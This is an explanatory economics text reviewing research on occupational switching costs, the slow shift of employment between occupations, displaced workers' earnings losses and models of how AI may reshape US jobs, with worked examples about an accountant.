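A government can pay for a course, shorten a licensing process or contribute to the cost of relocating, but it can do little about an accountant's dislike of sales work. Simulations of the Brazilian trade model suggest that paying workers to leave shrinking sectors tends to work better than retraining them, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The dynamics of labor market adjustment to trade liberalization*. Riker and Swanson explain that the payment gives workers an incentive to move to growing sectors, while the simulated retraining program compensates them without giving them that incentive.

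This advantage is partly built into the model, because a payment offsets C whatever C consists of, while a course can help only with skills. The payment also does not remove the obstacles. It shifts some of the cost to taxpayers, and some of the money goes to people who would have moved anyway.

Correcting mistaken beliefs about other occupations may be the cheapest way to reduce switching costs. In *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (2019), Belot, Kircher and Muller invited about 300 job seekers in Edinburgh to search for real jobs in a computer lab once a week for 12 weeks. Partway through, half of them got a new search page that suggested other occupations suited to their background. This group considered a wider range of jobs and got more interviews. The gains were largest among people who had been searching narrowly and had been out of work for a few months.

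The same economists tested automated occupational suggestions on people in the UK who had been unemployed for longer, in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice during Online Job Search?* (2022). People who received the suggestions found more jobs in the recommended occupations. They also seemed more likely to find stable work, but that effect was statistically significant only among those who used the site at least once.

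Some people evidently overlook occupations they could enter, and a few lines on a web page can help them. The experiments don't show how much of C comes from overlooking these options. They also involved people already looking for work, so they provide little evidence about an employed accountant who has never considered leaving.

### Adding AI to the model

In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (June 2026), Althoff and Reichardt use a model of this kind to predict how AI will move workers between 93 groups of occupations. They estimated the model from the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. In the model, workers have five kinds of skill (manual, math, social, technical and verbal), and they learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their ability.

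Althoff and Reichardt estimate a switching cost equivalent to losing 29% of one year's wage, or about $20,000 for the accountant on $70,000. That is far below most of the earlier estimates because the personal shocks in their model are small. They treat most of the unexplained variation in pay as noise that workers don't act on. The formula for movers and stayers shows that the numbers of movers don't explain the low cost. In their model, 86% of workers stay in their occupation each year. If the other 14% spread evenly over 92 equally attractive destinations, about 0.15% would go to each. Log(0.0015/0.86) is about −6.3, so the cost should be about 6.3 times the scale of the shocks. Their estimates, in log wages, are 0.340 for the cost and 0.053 for the scale, a ratio of 6.4.

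In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI can make everyone faster at a task, do the task without a worker, or lower the skill the task requires, which they call simplification. They asked several AI models to rate these effects for 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves 25% of workers' time on average and can take over 22% of tasks.

When AI simplifies tasks, unfamiliar occupations become easier to enter. Skills in the model range from 1 to 7, and a worker who is two points short of a task's requirement in one skill is about 16% less productive at it. If AI lowers that requirement by one point, the most common change in the moderate scenario, the productivity loss falls to about 4%, while the switching cost itself stays the same.

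In the moderate scenario, total pay rises by about half in construction and in building cleaning and maintenance. It falls in office support and in business and financial operations, which includes accountants. Some occupations lose more than half their workers. Employment and wages often move in opposite directions. Engineering and science occupations, for example, gain the most employment share, but their average wages do worst, because simplification lets more people compete for the jobs.

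If using AI costs employers nothing in training or reorganization, average wages across the economy rise by 28%, and the ratio between wages near the top and near the bottom falls by 24%. Using surveys of AI use in 2024, Althoff and Reichardt estimated these costs at about a quarter of a worker's output. With them included, average wages rise by only 0.3%, while the wage ratio still falls by 15%. Adoption will probably get cheaper, so 0.3% looks too pessimistic for the long run, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how much cheaper.

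Althoff and Reichardt's model predicts who moves where less reliably for detailed occupations than for broad groups. Before AI enters the model, the correlation between predicted and actual rates of movement is 0.56 across 22 broad groups, but only 0.20 across detailed occupations. The model also uses one switching cost for every move and every age, so entering law has the same switching cost as entering retail, apart from the difference in skills. Althoff and Reichardt estimate this cost from the choices of people at the end of their careers, although Traiberman's 2015 draft found that switching costs rise by nearly 1% with each year of age.

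In the simulations, current workers' gains from AI in the moderate scenario are worth a 15% to 45% raise for life, even after subtracting switching costs. The gains vary most among older workers, who have less time to benefit from a costly move. The model has no unemployment, so an accountant whose job disappears starts the next one without a gap in pay.

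## Why employment moves between occupations so slowly

Switching costs keep workers in their current occupations. As a result, each occupation's share of employment stays much the same for years after a technology has changed employers' demand for that occupation's work.

Employment can move between occupations in two ways. Workers can leave a shrinking occupation for a growing one, which could take only a year or two. Or young people can enter different occupations from the ones older workers are retiring from, which doesn't require anyone to switch but takes decades.

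Suppose 2% of all workers are accountants, and new software means that employers will eventually want only half as many. One in 36 accountants retires each year, and none of them changes occupation. If no young people become accountants, the occupation halves in about 25 years. If 1% of young people still choose accounting, it shrinks by only a quarter in that time. Over five years, retirements can shrink it by at most 13%, so if demand falls faster, existing accountants have to do most of the adjusting.

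### Factories after 1900, computers after 1980

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how US workers adjusted to two waves of technology that raised demand for some occupations relative to others. Electricity and the assembly line changed manufacturing after 1900, and information and communications technology (ICT) spread after 1980. The paper uses census data on men aged 16 to 64 and follows each wave for about 40 years.

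Exposure has a different meaning here from AI exposure, because it identifies the occupations that stood to gain. For each occupation, Adão and colleagues calculated:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of the occupation's workers in the industry) × S

For the earlier wave, S is 1 for manufacturing industries and 0 for all others. For the later wave, S is the share of an industry's costs that goes to ICT products and services. Suppose 60% of an occupation's workers are in banking, which spends 5% of its costs on ICT, and 40% are in retail, which spends 1%. The occupation's exposure is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%. The most exposed occupations included machinists and toolmakers in the earlier wave, and scientists, instructors and managers in the later one.

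After 1900, employment in the exposed occupations grew quickly, while manufacturing pay rose little relative to pay elsewhere. After 1980, pay in the exposed occupations rose within a decade, but their share of employment did not grow noticeably until after 2000. The early rise in pay is evidence that the delay was not just due to computers spreading slowly, because pay would also have been slow to rise if employers had been slow to want these workers.

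In the first wave, men aged 30 and over moved into the growing occupations almost as much as younger men did, but in the second, the growth came almost entirely from men under 30. Because these age groups contain different people in each census, Adão and colleagues also tracked groups by year of birth and found the same pattern. ICT-intensive occupations grew faster among younger than older workers in all 17 developed countries they examined.

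The third difference was in skill distance. Adão and colleagues described each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks. After 1980, the growing occupations involved tasks unlike those of most other jobs, a pattern that was absent after 1900. An occupation with average distance from the rest gained about 13% in employment by 2019 for each standard deviation of ICT exposure. One that was a standard deviation more distant gained only about 5%, and its pay rose more. The evidence for 1900 is weaker because nobody recorded tasks in detail then, so the comparison assumes that occupations heavy in cognitive work in 1980 were also relatively heavy in it 80 years earlier.

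### How specific skills slow the transition

Adão and colleagues built a model to test whether skill specificity, meaning how poorly skills transfer between the improved technology and the old one, could explain these patterns. Each worker takes whichever job pays more for the skills they have, but chooses those skills only once, on entering the labor market. For small changes, the labor that a generation supplies to the improved technology, relative to the old one, changes by:

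x = ηω + ψq

Here ω is the current change in relative pay, and q adds up the changes the generation expected over its career when it entered, with later years discounted. The elasticity η measures how readily people of any age switch when pay changes. When skills are very specific, η is low. The parameter ψ measures how strongly entrants' choice of skills responds to future pay. Employers' demand changes by:

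x = −θω + (θ − 1)A

A is the improvement in productivity, and θ measures how easily employers can substitute one kind of labor for the other. Adão and colleagues set θ at 3, ψ at 0.4, the discount rate at 2% a year and the share of workers replaced each year at 1/36. With those values, a 10% improvement in productivity has roughly the following effects.

| Years after the improvement | Employment, η = 0 | Pay, η = 0 | Employment, η = 3 | Pay, η = 3 |
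|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +6.7% | +10.0% | +3.3% |
| 10 | +8.7% | +3.8% | +13.2% | +2.3% |
| 20 | +13.0% | +2.3% | +15.0% | +1.7% |
| 40 | +16.3% | +1.2% | +16.8% | +1.1% |

If η is zero, no incumbent workers switch occupations, so employers bid up the pay of the few people who already have the right skills. The high pay attracts entrants, and employment takes ten years to get halfway to its long-run level. If η is 3, more than half of the shift happens immediately. Pay then rises less, so young people have less reason to choose different occupations from older workers.

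An η of zero fits the ICT wave well, and a very large η fits the manufacturing wave. Adão and colleagues also tried making entrants more responsive, replacing workers faster and changing θ, but none of these changes reproduced the pattern after 1900. But they chose η to match how little older workers moved, so the fit doesn't show why so few of them did. They acknowledge that skill distance may explain only part of the difference. The comparison also covers only two waves, and much else changed in the United States between them.

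Slow adjustment reduces welfare because people work for years in jobs where the new technology cannot help them. Adão and colleagues measure this loss as the gap between the technology's actual benefits and those it would bring if employment reached its long-run pattern immediately. Raising η from 0 to 3 cuts the loss by about a third. Early generations bear most of it, since they consume much less than later ones. In the model, letting some older workers choose their skills again, as if they had retrained, has much the same effect as raising η.

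Adão and colleagues leave open whether AI will resemble factory technology or ICT. If AI lowers the skill that unfamiliar tasks require, as Althoff and Reichardt expect, existing workers should find it easier to change occupations than workers did after 1980.

### Who does the moving?

If employment shifts between occupations mainly through the choices of new entrants, the average age of workers in a shrinking occupation should rise. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job is “Getting Old”*, tested this on 330 US occupations between 1980 and 2005. The average worker's age rose by 3.3 years. It rose by an extra 0.78 years in an occupation whose share of total employment fell by one percentage point, mainly because the share of its workers under 30 fell.

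Autor and Dorn also compared local areas that began with many or few routine jobs, such as bookkeeping and repetitive factory work. Where routine jobs declined, young workers with some college education shifted mostly toward better-paid occupations. Older workers with the same education shifted mostly toward low-paid ones, as did workers of all ages without any college education. These figures compare the make-up of each area's workforce over time, so they don't show what happened to individual workers.

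Monthly survey data show more directly how people enter and leave routine jobs. The share of people aged 16 to 75 in the US who held these jobs fell from a peak of 36% to 27% in 2012. In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) calculated how much smaller the fall would have been if particular flows into or out of these jobs had stayed at their earlier rates.

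| Flow held at its earlier rate | Share of the fall avoided by 2007 | Share avoided by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| From unemployment into routine jobs | 17% | 37% |
| From outside the labor force into routine jobs | 5% | 29% |
| From routine jobs to outside the labor force | 12% | 0.1% |
| All three | 34% | 64% |

Routine employment shrank mainly because fewer people got routine jobs. Changes in how often routine workers became unemployed made almost no difference. About half the effect of reduced hiring from unemployment came from hiring fewer people whose last job had been routine. In the late 1970s, 23% of unemployed routine manual workers found another routine manual job each month, compared with 14% after the 2007–2009 recession.

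These calculations leave out people who moved directly from one job to another, because in 1994 the survey changed how it recorded occupations. They also don't isolate the effect of technology. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu estimate in a later paper, *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, that automation alone explains a relatively small part of the decline in routine work and the accompanying rise in low-paid manual work and non-employment.

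The best evidence that follows individual workers comes from a trade shock. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used US employment records from 2000 to 2019 to compare areas facing more and less competition from Chinese imports. Moves to other sectors, with or without a change of occupation, accounted for less than 15% of the manufacturing jobs lost to imports.

Total employment in the affected areas more than recovered after 2010, almost entirely because young adults and immigrants took their first US jobs there, often in low-paid services. Manufacturing declined over the long run mostly because fewer young, US-born white men without degrees entered it. Incumbent workers became less likely to take a job in another area. Most kept working but did not fully recover their earnings; as Autor and colleagues put it, they "age in place".

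An area's employment can therefore recover even if its original workers do not. The same could happen in an occupation that adjusts through new entrants. This is also why economists looking for early effects of AI watch the hiring of young people so closely.

### How often people really change occupation

Surveys can make switching occupation look more common than it is. In US survey data that code people's jobs afresh at each interview, 45% of workers appear to switch every year, but Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers (2025), in *Confused about Careers*, estimate that the true figure is about 20%.

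Most of the difference comes from coding errors. A worker describes the job in their own words, and a professional coder picks an occupation from a list of hundreds. An accountant who says "I do the books" one year and "I prepare financial reports" the next may get two different codes. If coders choose correctly 90% of the time, they will code both interviews correctly for only 81% of workers who stay in the same occupation. Nearly a fifth of these workers will then seem to have changed occupation.

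To correct for this, Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues used the same 1994 survey change that complicated the study of routine jobs. Since then, interviewers have first asked whether the person's employer or duties have changed, and if not, they keep the old code. By comparing apparent moves before and after the change, the researchers isolated false moves among people who had stayed put. Those false moves reflect one round of errors in each of two interviews, so the table of their probabilities, T, is the table of coding errors, Γ, multiplied by itself:

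T = Γ × Γ

The matrix square root of T gives the probability that coders mistake any one occupation for any other. The method assumes that errors depend only on the person's true occupation and don't change the overall size of any occupation. Removing the errors strengthened the link between task distance and mobility. Coders also tend to confuse occupations with similar tasks, so the error rate works as a measure of distance.

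The correction also changes international comparisons. In *Danish Flexicurity and Occupational Mobility*, Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers (2025) compared Danish and US workers who moved directly between employers from 2011 to 2019. Danish employers report occupations to the government, so Danish records contain few such errors. Under a classification of 209 occupations, 29% of the Danish workers changed occupation. The US figure was 55% before correction and 36% after it.

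Danes also change employers less often, so their monthly rate of changing employer and occupation together is 60% to 65% of the US rate, while their rate of changing employer within the same occupation is about 90%. Denmark's "flexicurity" system, which makes it easy to lay people off and supports them generously afterward, seems to help people find new employers more than new occupations. Licensing is unlikely to explain the gap, since it covers a smaller share of occupations in Denmark (about 14%) than in the United States (around 45%).

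Even when many workers truly change occupation, employment shifts between occupations slowly, because most of the moves cancel out. If 100 accountants become managers and 90 managers become accountants, 190 people have changed occupation but accounting has lost only 10 workers. In both countries, about a tenth of the occupation changes would have been enough to produce the same net shift.

### When technology blocks the way up

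Technology can also make it harder for workers already in an occupation to move to better jobs. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, used more than 18 million US résumés to trace moves between occupations from 2000 to 2017. They combined these moves with local wages to calculate each occupation's "career value", the present value of what someone in it could expect to earn over their working life. Two jobs with the same pay can have different career values if only one tends to lead to management.

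Between 2000 and 2016, higher wages raised the average career value by about $16,100 in 2000 dollars, but fewer moves into better-paid occupations lowered it by $12,500. Production workers, for example, became less likely to move into management or engineering.

To find out how much industrial robots contributed, Petrova and colleagues estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries. They used robot adoption in Europe to separate advances in technology from local conditions in the United States. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Lower wages explain about two-thirds of this, and worse prospects of moving up explain the rest. The estimate depends on robots having been distributed according to each area's mix of industries, but actual adoption was more concentrated.

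Workers with 6 to 20 years' experience lost the most, probably because they had invested in skills for a particular career path. Newer workers could change direction more easily, and the most senior had experience and contacts that made them harder to replace. College graduates lost about as much as everyone else. Many affected workers never lost a job, so counts of displaced workers leave them out.

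## What workers lose: job loss and occupational decline compared

Economists have used two approaches to measure what workers lose when demand for their work falls, and the results seem to conflict. Five years after losing a long-held job, workers still earn about 25% less than they otherwise would have, while workers who start out in an occupation that later shrinks earn only 2% to 5% less over the following decades.

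The 25% figure covers only people who lost their jobs, while the 2% to 5% figure covers everyone who was in the occupation at the start.

### What a layoff costs

Modern estimates of the cost of job loss start with Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*. They had quarterly earnings for 5% of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986. They selected people who had worked for the same employer since at least 1974 and left between 1980 and 1986, after the employer cut its workforce by 30% or more from its late-1970s peak. Some of these people may have quit, but most probably lost their jobs. The study compared them with workers who stayed with one employer throughout.

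The table shows average annual earnings, in 1987 dollars, for the workers who left at the end of 1981. It comes from a companion article, *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993).

| | 1974–79 average | 1981 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced at the end of 1981 | $21,868 | $20,258 | $19,759 |
| Stayed with one employer | $24,672 | $25,200 | $27,767 |

The annual pay gap between the groups grew from about $2,800 in the 1970s to $8,000 in 1986, so the displaced workers lost about $5,200 a year, nearly a quarter of their former pay. Comparing their pay in 1981 and 1986 would show a loss of only $500, partly because their pay had already started to fall before they left.

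For all the workers displaced between 1980 and 1986, the earnings loss was also about 25% in the fifth year, barely smaller than in the third. If it lasted until they were 65, each would lose about $80,000 in present value. Unemployment could explain at most a quarter of that total, because almost everyone had found steady work within 18 months. Most of the loss came from lower pay in the new job.

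Skill distance explains part of the drop in pay. Manufacturing workers who left manufacturing lost 38% of their old earnings, compared with 17% for those who found a job in the same narrow industry. But 17% is still a large loss for people doing similar work. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that some of these workers had skills that only their old employer could use, or had been unusually well suited to the job, while others had earned a union premium, or had accepted low pay early on in return for higher pay later. Workers can lose all of these advantages when they change employers, even if they do the same work.

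The losses varied much more by place and industry than by age. Workers displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, during a deep slump, lost 34% in the fifth year, while those displaced in Philadelphia in 1985, when jobs were easier to find, lost 19%. Workers from steel and other primary metals industries lost 40%, while those from finance, insurance and real estate lost less than 4%.

The 25% figure applies only to long-tenured workers, who made up about 18% of displaced workers nationally. People with less tenure usually lose less. However, Jacobson and colleagues left out the roughly one in four long-tenured leavers who never again had earnings in Pennsylvania's records. Some had moved away or become self-employed, but others were out of work. Counting all of them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

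### When employers want skills that displaced workers lack

The Pennsylvania records don't include workers' occupations, so they can't show how much of the loss came from changes in the work itself. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) measured those changes with a database of nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. Their measure of technological change in an occupation is the increase from 2007 to 2017 in the share of its advertisements that asked for computer or software skills. If the share for accountants rose from 40% to 65%, for example, the measure would be 25 percentage points.

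Braxton and Taska then looked at 6,742 people who had lost jobs, using a national survey that records their occupation and earnings before and after. Displaced workers lost about 3.4% more of their earnings when their old occupation's software requirements had risen by one standard deviation more. The effect was about the same for men and women, for workers above and below 45, and for those with more and less education. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

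Their explanation is that a worker can fall behind without noticing while employed. Suppose an accounting firm pays $70,000 for work on its old system. New jobs elsewhere use a better system and pay $77,000, but only to people who already know it. Accountants who don't know it can keep working at the old firm. If they lose their jobs, the only work open to them is bookkeeping at $49,000.

Now suppose the firm closes and 40% of its accountants don't know the new system. Average pay falls to 0.4 × $49,000 + 0.6 × $77,000 = $65,800, a loss of 6%, even though most of the accountants get a raise. In general, if π is the share without the new skill, γ the proportional raise for those who have it, and η the proportional pay cut for those who don't, average pay falls whenever:

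π > γ / (γ + η)

Here γ is 0.1 and η is 0.3, so average pay falls if more than a quarter of the accountants lack the skill.

The survey results fit this account. According to the Stone Centre's summary of the research, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, the extra losses came from people who changed occupation. Nearly 80% of people who left the occupations with the fastest-rising software requirements moved to an occupation that had required fewer computer skills in 2007, compared with about 30% of those who left the occupations with the slowest-rising requirements. The extra losses were as large for people who found work within seven weeks as for those who took longer, which suggests that their skills had become outdated before the layoff.

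The 45% estimate depends on the job advertisements reflecting real changes in the work. Employers with plenty of applicants, as many had after the 2007–2009 recession, can ask for skills the job hardly needs. But Braxton and Taska got similar results when they measured computer skills with O\*NET, which relies on workers and occupational experts instead of advertisements.

On average, the occupations in which software requirements rose fastest kept nearly the same share of employment, and their pay grew faster than in other occupations. The layoffs may also have had nothing to do with technology. Braxton and Taska therefore show that new technology makes losing a job more expensive, even in an occupation that is doing well.

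### Losing a job in an occupation that technology is shrinking

A layoff also hurts workers more when demand for their occupation is falling. Bana found that displaced US workers from occupations with weaker employment growth had worse outcomes, and that their difficulties had more to do with their skills than with what their old employer produced. A program for workers from declining industries could therefore miss many people who need help, such as bookkeepers laid off by thriving hospitals.

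In April 2026, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, published a research note on workers displaced from occupations that technology was shrinking. They used long-running surveys that follow more than 20,000 Americans from two generations, and identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980. Press reports such as Lichtenberg's *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (2026), in Fortune, give the note's main results but few details of the method, so its results deserve less weight here than those from published studies.

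Workers who lost jobs in those occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their initial earnings loss was more than 3% larger. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and by 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. If a never-displaced accountant's pay rose 30% over those years, from $70,000 to $91,000, the pay of an accountant displaced by technology would rise from $70,000 to about $84,000.

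Mei and Rindels attribute much of the damage to occupational downgrading. The displaced workers tended to move into more routine jobs that required less analysis and less interaction with people. Those who lost jobs between the ages of 25 and 35 also accumulated less wealth, largely because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at any given age. However, the ten-year losses of younger, college-educated and urban workers were about half as large as those of other technology-displaced workers.

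The note classifies people by occupation, so if accounting was shrinking, it seems to count an accountant as displaced by technology even if their employer went bankrupt for unrelated reasons. Its figures would then estimate what workers lose when they are laid off from a shrinking occupation, whatever caused the layoff.

### Starting out in an occupation that later shrinks

None of these estimates includes people who kept their jobs. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses records covering the entire Swedish population to study everyone in a shrinking occupation. It identifies the 1985 occupations of about 877,000 people who were employed and aged 25 to 36 that year, and adds up their earnings from 1986 to 2013.

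In this study of Swedish workers, an occupation counts as declining if employment in the matching US occupation fell by more than 25% between 1984 and 2016. The US data list small occupations separately, so they distinguish typists, whose numbers collapsed, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. Using US data also prevents the Swedish workers' own career choices from influencing the measure of decline. About 13% of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that later declined by this definition, such as typist, seamstress and machine fitter.

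People who expect an occupation to shrink may avoid it, and those who enter anyway may have fewer alternatives. Edin and colleagues therefore wanted to isolate unexpected declines. They used forecasts published in 1986 by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which sorted hundreds of occupations into five categories from "declining" to "increasing faster than average". They compared Swedish workers whose occupations had the same outlook in the mid-1980s, only some of which then shrank. A young person choosing between two such occupations had little reason to think that one was riskier.

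Men in the declining occupations had scored lower on the army's tests of cognitive ability and of traits such as coping with stress, but Edin and colleagues found no such differences among men of the same age, education, region and earnings.

| By 2013, relative to workers in other occupations | Compared with similar workers | Also in similar occupations and industries |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in the starting occupation | About 33% lower | 18% to 26% lower |
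| Total earnings since 1986 | 5% lower | 2% lower |
| Time in employment since 1986 | 6 months less | 2 months less |
| Chance of still being in the 1985 occupation | 11 points lower | 4.5 points lower |

Neither column is clearly the better estimate. The last column compares more similar people, but their occupations also differed less in how far they shrank, so one would expect a smaller loss.

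In both columns, the effect on staying in the occupation was about seven to nine times as large as the effect on earnings, relative to the decline in the occupation's employment. Only 29% of the whole sample was still in the same occupation after 28 years, so an 11-point drop is large. Many people evidently left in time or found other work that paid nearly as well.

Edin and colleagues consider 2% to 5% an upper limit on the average loss. They compare workers in declining occupations with other workers, who probably gained from new technology, so part of the gap reflects those gains. The comparison could also understate the loss if former typists crowded into secretarial jobs and lowered pay there. When Edin and colleagues left out groups that mixed declining and other occupations, the estimated loss was only slightly larger, at 3% to 6%.

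### Who lost most in Sweden

Workers in the lowest-paid third of a declining occupation lost 8% to 11% of their earnings and more than a year of employment. Since the average loss across all workers in the occupation was 2% to 5% of earnings, the other two-thirds must have lost a few percent at most.

A simple model of occupational choice predicts the opposite. Suppose typists can become cashiers at no cost. The worst typists must also be poor cashiers, because otherwise they would have chosen to be cashiers already. They therefore earn about the same in either job and lose little by switching. The best typists are unlikely to all be excellent cashiers, so they lose more.

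To match the data, Edin and colleagues added two assumptions. People who would be good at the new work find a job in it quickly, while others search for a long time. Some workers also lose their jobs and have to search. Under these assumptions, the best typists can leave at a good moment for a job they do well, while the worst stay until a layoff forces them out and then spend months looking.

In Sweden, both the lowest-paid and the highest-paid workers were more likely to leave declining occupations than those in the middle, although the result for the highest-paid is uncertain. The lowest-paid third of workers in declining occupations spent 63 more days unemployed than similar workers in other occupations, about a fifth more than usual.

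Kogan and colleagues used patents to measure labor-augmenting technology and found that the best-paid workers lost the most. This is compatible with the Swedish result, because that technology raised demand for the occupation while making old expertise less valuable. In the Swedish declines, employers wanted less of the occupation's work altogether, and workers' losses depended mostly on whether they had other work to move to.

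Ek (2025), in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, measured specialization directly as the gap between what workers get from their occupation and what they would get from their best alternative. Generalists, who had a small gap, were much more likely to leave routine work, and their wages then grew as fast as those of similar people who had never done routine work. Specialists in routine work mostly stayed, and their wages grew more slowly.

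By this logic, an accountant who is also good with clients can leave accounting if pay falls, while a colleague who is good only at accounting has to accept the lower pay.

### Similar losses in Norway and the United States

Two studies from 2026 applied the Swedish approach to more recent declines and got similar results. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026) followed 1.1 million people aged 22 to 45 who were employed in 2007. Those who started in an occupation that had shrunk by at least 25% by 2024, such as secretaries, mail clerks, graphic artists and photographers, earned 4.7% less over the whole period, a loss of about one year's pay.

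The Norwegian one-year figure is uncertain because its margin of error just includes zero. But when Barth and colleagues measured the loss in kroner instead of relative to starting pay, it was about a million at 2022 prices and clearly different from zero.

In *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* (2026), the same four economists linked the 2000 census to the subsequent earnings of more than 2.4 million workers. Those whose occupations later shrank by at least 25% earned about 5% less through 2020.

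| | Sweden | Norway | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1986–2013 | 2007–2024 | 2000–2020 |
| Total earnings | 2% to 5% lower | 4.7% lower | About 5% lower |
| Time in employment | 1% to 2% less | No clear difference | Slightly more |

In Norway, workers from declining occupations worked 0.4 fewer years than others, but this difference vanished once the researchers compared people of similar age, education and background. In the United States, workers from declining occupations worked slightly more quarters than others and still earned less, so their loss must have come from lower wages, shorter hours or both while in work. In Sweden, part of the earnings loss came from time out of work. Increased unemployment accounts for about a third of the lost employment there, and government retraining for just under a tenth.

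Americans also changed occupation often, although many stayed in the same one. Their children's later occupations were much less closely related to whether the household head had worked in a growing or a shrinking occupation in 2000. This fits the evidence that young people adjust by entering different occupations from older workers.

Workers who leave a declining occupation can end up in another declining one. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, by Song, Brand and colleagues, studied occupation changes between 2018 and 2024 among US workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. It classified occupations as growing, stable or declining using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections. Of the people who left a declining occupation, 38% went to another declining one. Only 30% of those moves were to an occupation that typically paid at least 5% more, compared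 with 43% of moves from a declining to a growing occupation.

Song and colleagues' counts of moves imply that about 28% of people who left declining occupations entered growing ones, and that moves to other declining occupations were about 1.4 times as common. They also write that people leaving declining occupations are 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one. This overstates the difference, because 5.2 is an odds ratio measured relative to people leaving stable occupations.

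### How both estimates can be right

Suppose an occupation of 100 accountants shrinks. Twenty lose their jobs, and each earns 20% less over the rest of the period than they would have otherwise, while the other 80 lose nothing. No accountant loses 4%, but the average loss is 0.2 × 20% = 4%, about what the studies of Sweden, Norway and the United States found.

The actual comparison is a little more complicated, because people in other occupations lose jobs too, and those who keep their jobs in a shrinking occupation may still miss out on raises. The measured gap is roughly:

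gap = p × L + (1 − p) × S − p₀ × L₀

Here p is the share of workers in the shrinking occupation who lose their jobs, L is what a layoff costs them, and S is the loss of those who are never laid off. For workers in other occupations, p₀ is the share who lose their jobs and L₀ is what it costs them. Suppose 25% of the accountants lose their jobs at a cost of 25% each, and the remaining accountants lose 1% each. In other occupations, 15% of workers lose their jobs at a cost of 20% each. The gap in average losses is then 6.25% + 0.75% − 3% = 4%.

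No study has measured all of these terms for the same workers, but there is evidence on several. The Goldman Sachs results suggest that L is larger than L₀. Jacobson and colleagues found that workers who kept their jobs at struggling firms lost about a fifth as much as those who were laid off, so S is probably above zero. In the Swedish data, workers from declining occupations were hardly more likely than others to have been unemployed at some point, which suggests that p was only slightly larger than p₀.

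Jacobson and colleagues' 25% is a loss in a single year, so it isn't directly comparable with a loss over most of a career. Someone who loses a job halfway through a 28-year period and earns 25% less from then on loses about 12.5% of their earnings over the whole period.

### Why the averages are mild

Occupations usually shrink slowly. A 25% fall between 1984 and 2016, the minimum in the Swedish study, is less than 1% a year. If one worker in 36 retires each year, as in the earlier example, retirements alone reduce the workforce by almost 3% a year. Employers as a whole could therefore have shrunk the occupation by a quarter while replacing two out of three retirees.

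This arithmetic describes what was possible for the occupation as a whole; individual firms still closed or laid people off. It helps explain why Swedish workers changed occupation so much and spent so little extra time unemployed. Gradual decline also harms the surrounding area less than a plant closure, which puts hundreds of people with similar skills on the local job market at once.

Among older workers in Sweden, those aged 37 to 48 in 1985, people whose occupation shrank lost between four and eight months of employment. About half of that loss came from retiring slightly earlier.

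The average loss was about the same in the United States as in Sweden, although the American welfare system is much less generous. Sweden's welfare system may therefore not be the main reason losses there were small. The country does spend heavily on helping unemployed people find work, and Edin and colleagues think its retraining programs may have contributed. All three studies measure earnings before taxes and benefits, so they would show no difference between a Swede and an American who both lose 5% of their earnings, even if the two end up with very different incomes. The welfare system may matter more for how people cope with the loss than for its average size.

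The two lines of research also study different workers. Jacobson and colleagues chose long-serving workers from firms that had lost at least 30% of their jobs, many of them in a region in deep recession. The studies of occupational decline include people who had held their job for a year and changed career soon afterward. Workers with little tenure have few firm-specific skills to lose, and young workers have time to change direction, so including them lowers the average loss.

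### A faster or broader shock

A severe shock could raise two terms in the formula for the gap, the share of people who lose their jobs and how much each of them loses. If the share of accountants laid off doubled from 20% to 40%, and each lost 30% instead of 20%, the average loss across all accountants would triple, from 4% to 12%.

If an occupation has to shrink by 25% in five years, retirements would cover only about half of the fall. About 12 in every 100 workers would still have to move to other occupations or stop working, with little time to choose a good moment.

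There is good evidence that workers lose more from layoffs when jobs are scarce. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that men displaced when US unemployment was above 8% lost twice as much as those displaced when it was below 6%, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021). In Sweden, workers from declining occupations lost most during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. In the Goldman Sachs note, technology-displaced workers spent longer unemployed than other displaced workers, and a recession widened that gap by about three weeks. A recession also raised their risk of leaving the labor force, relative to other displaced workers, by five percentage points.

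These findings come from ordinary recessions, after which demand for most kinds of work recovered. A technology that reduced demand for many occupations at once could have a similar but longer-lasting effect, because the occupations that displaced workers usually move to would be shrinking too. The studies compare declining occupations with others that were mostly doing well, so they can't show what happens when few occupations are doing well.

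The main forecast in Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market* is that AI will displace 6% to 7% of US workers and raise the unemployment rate by 0.6 percentage points as employers adopt it widely over about ten years. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, says the effects would be much larger if most of the change came early.

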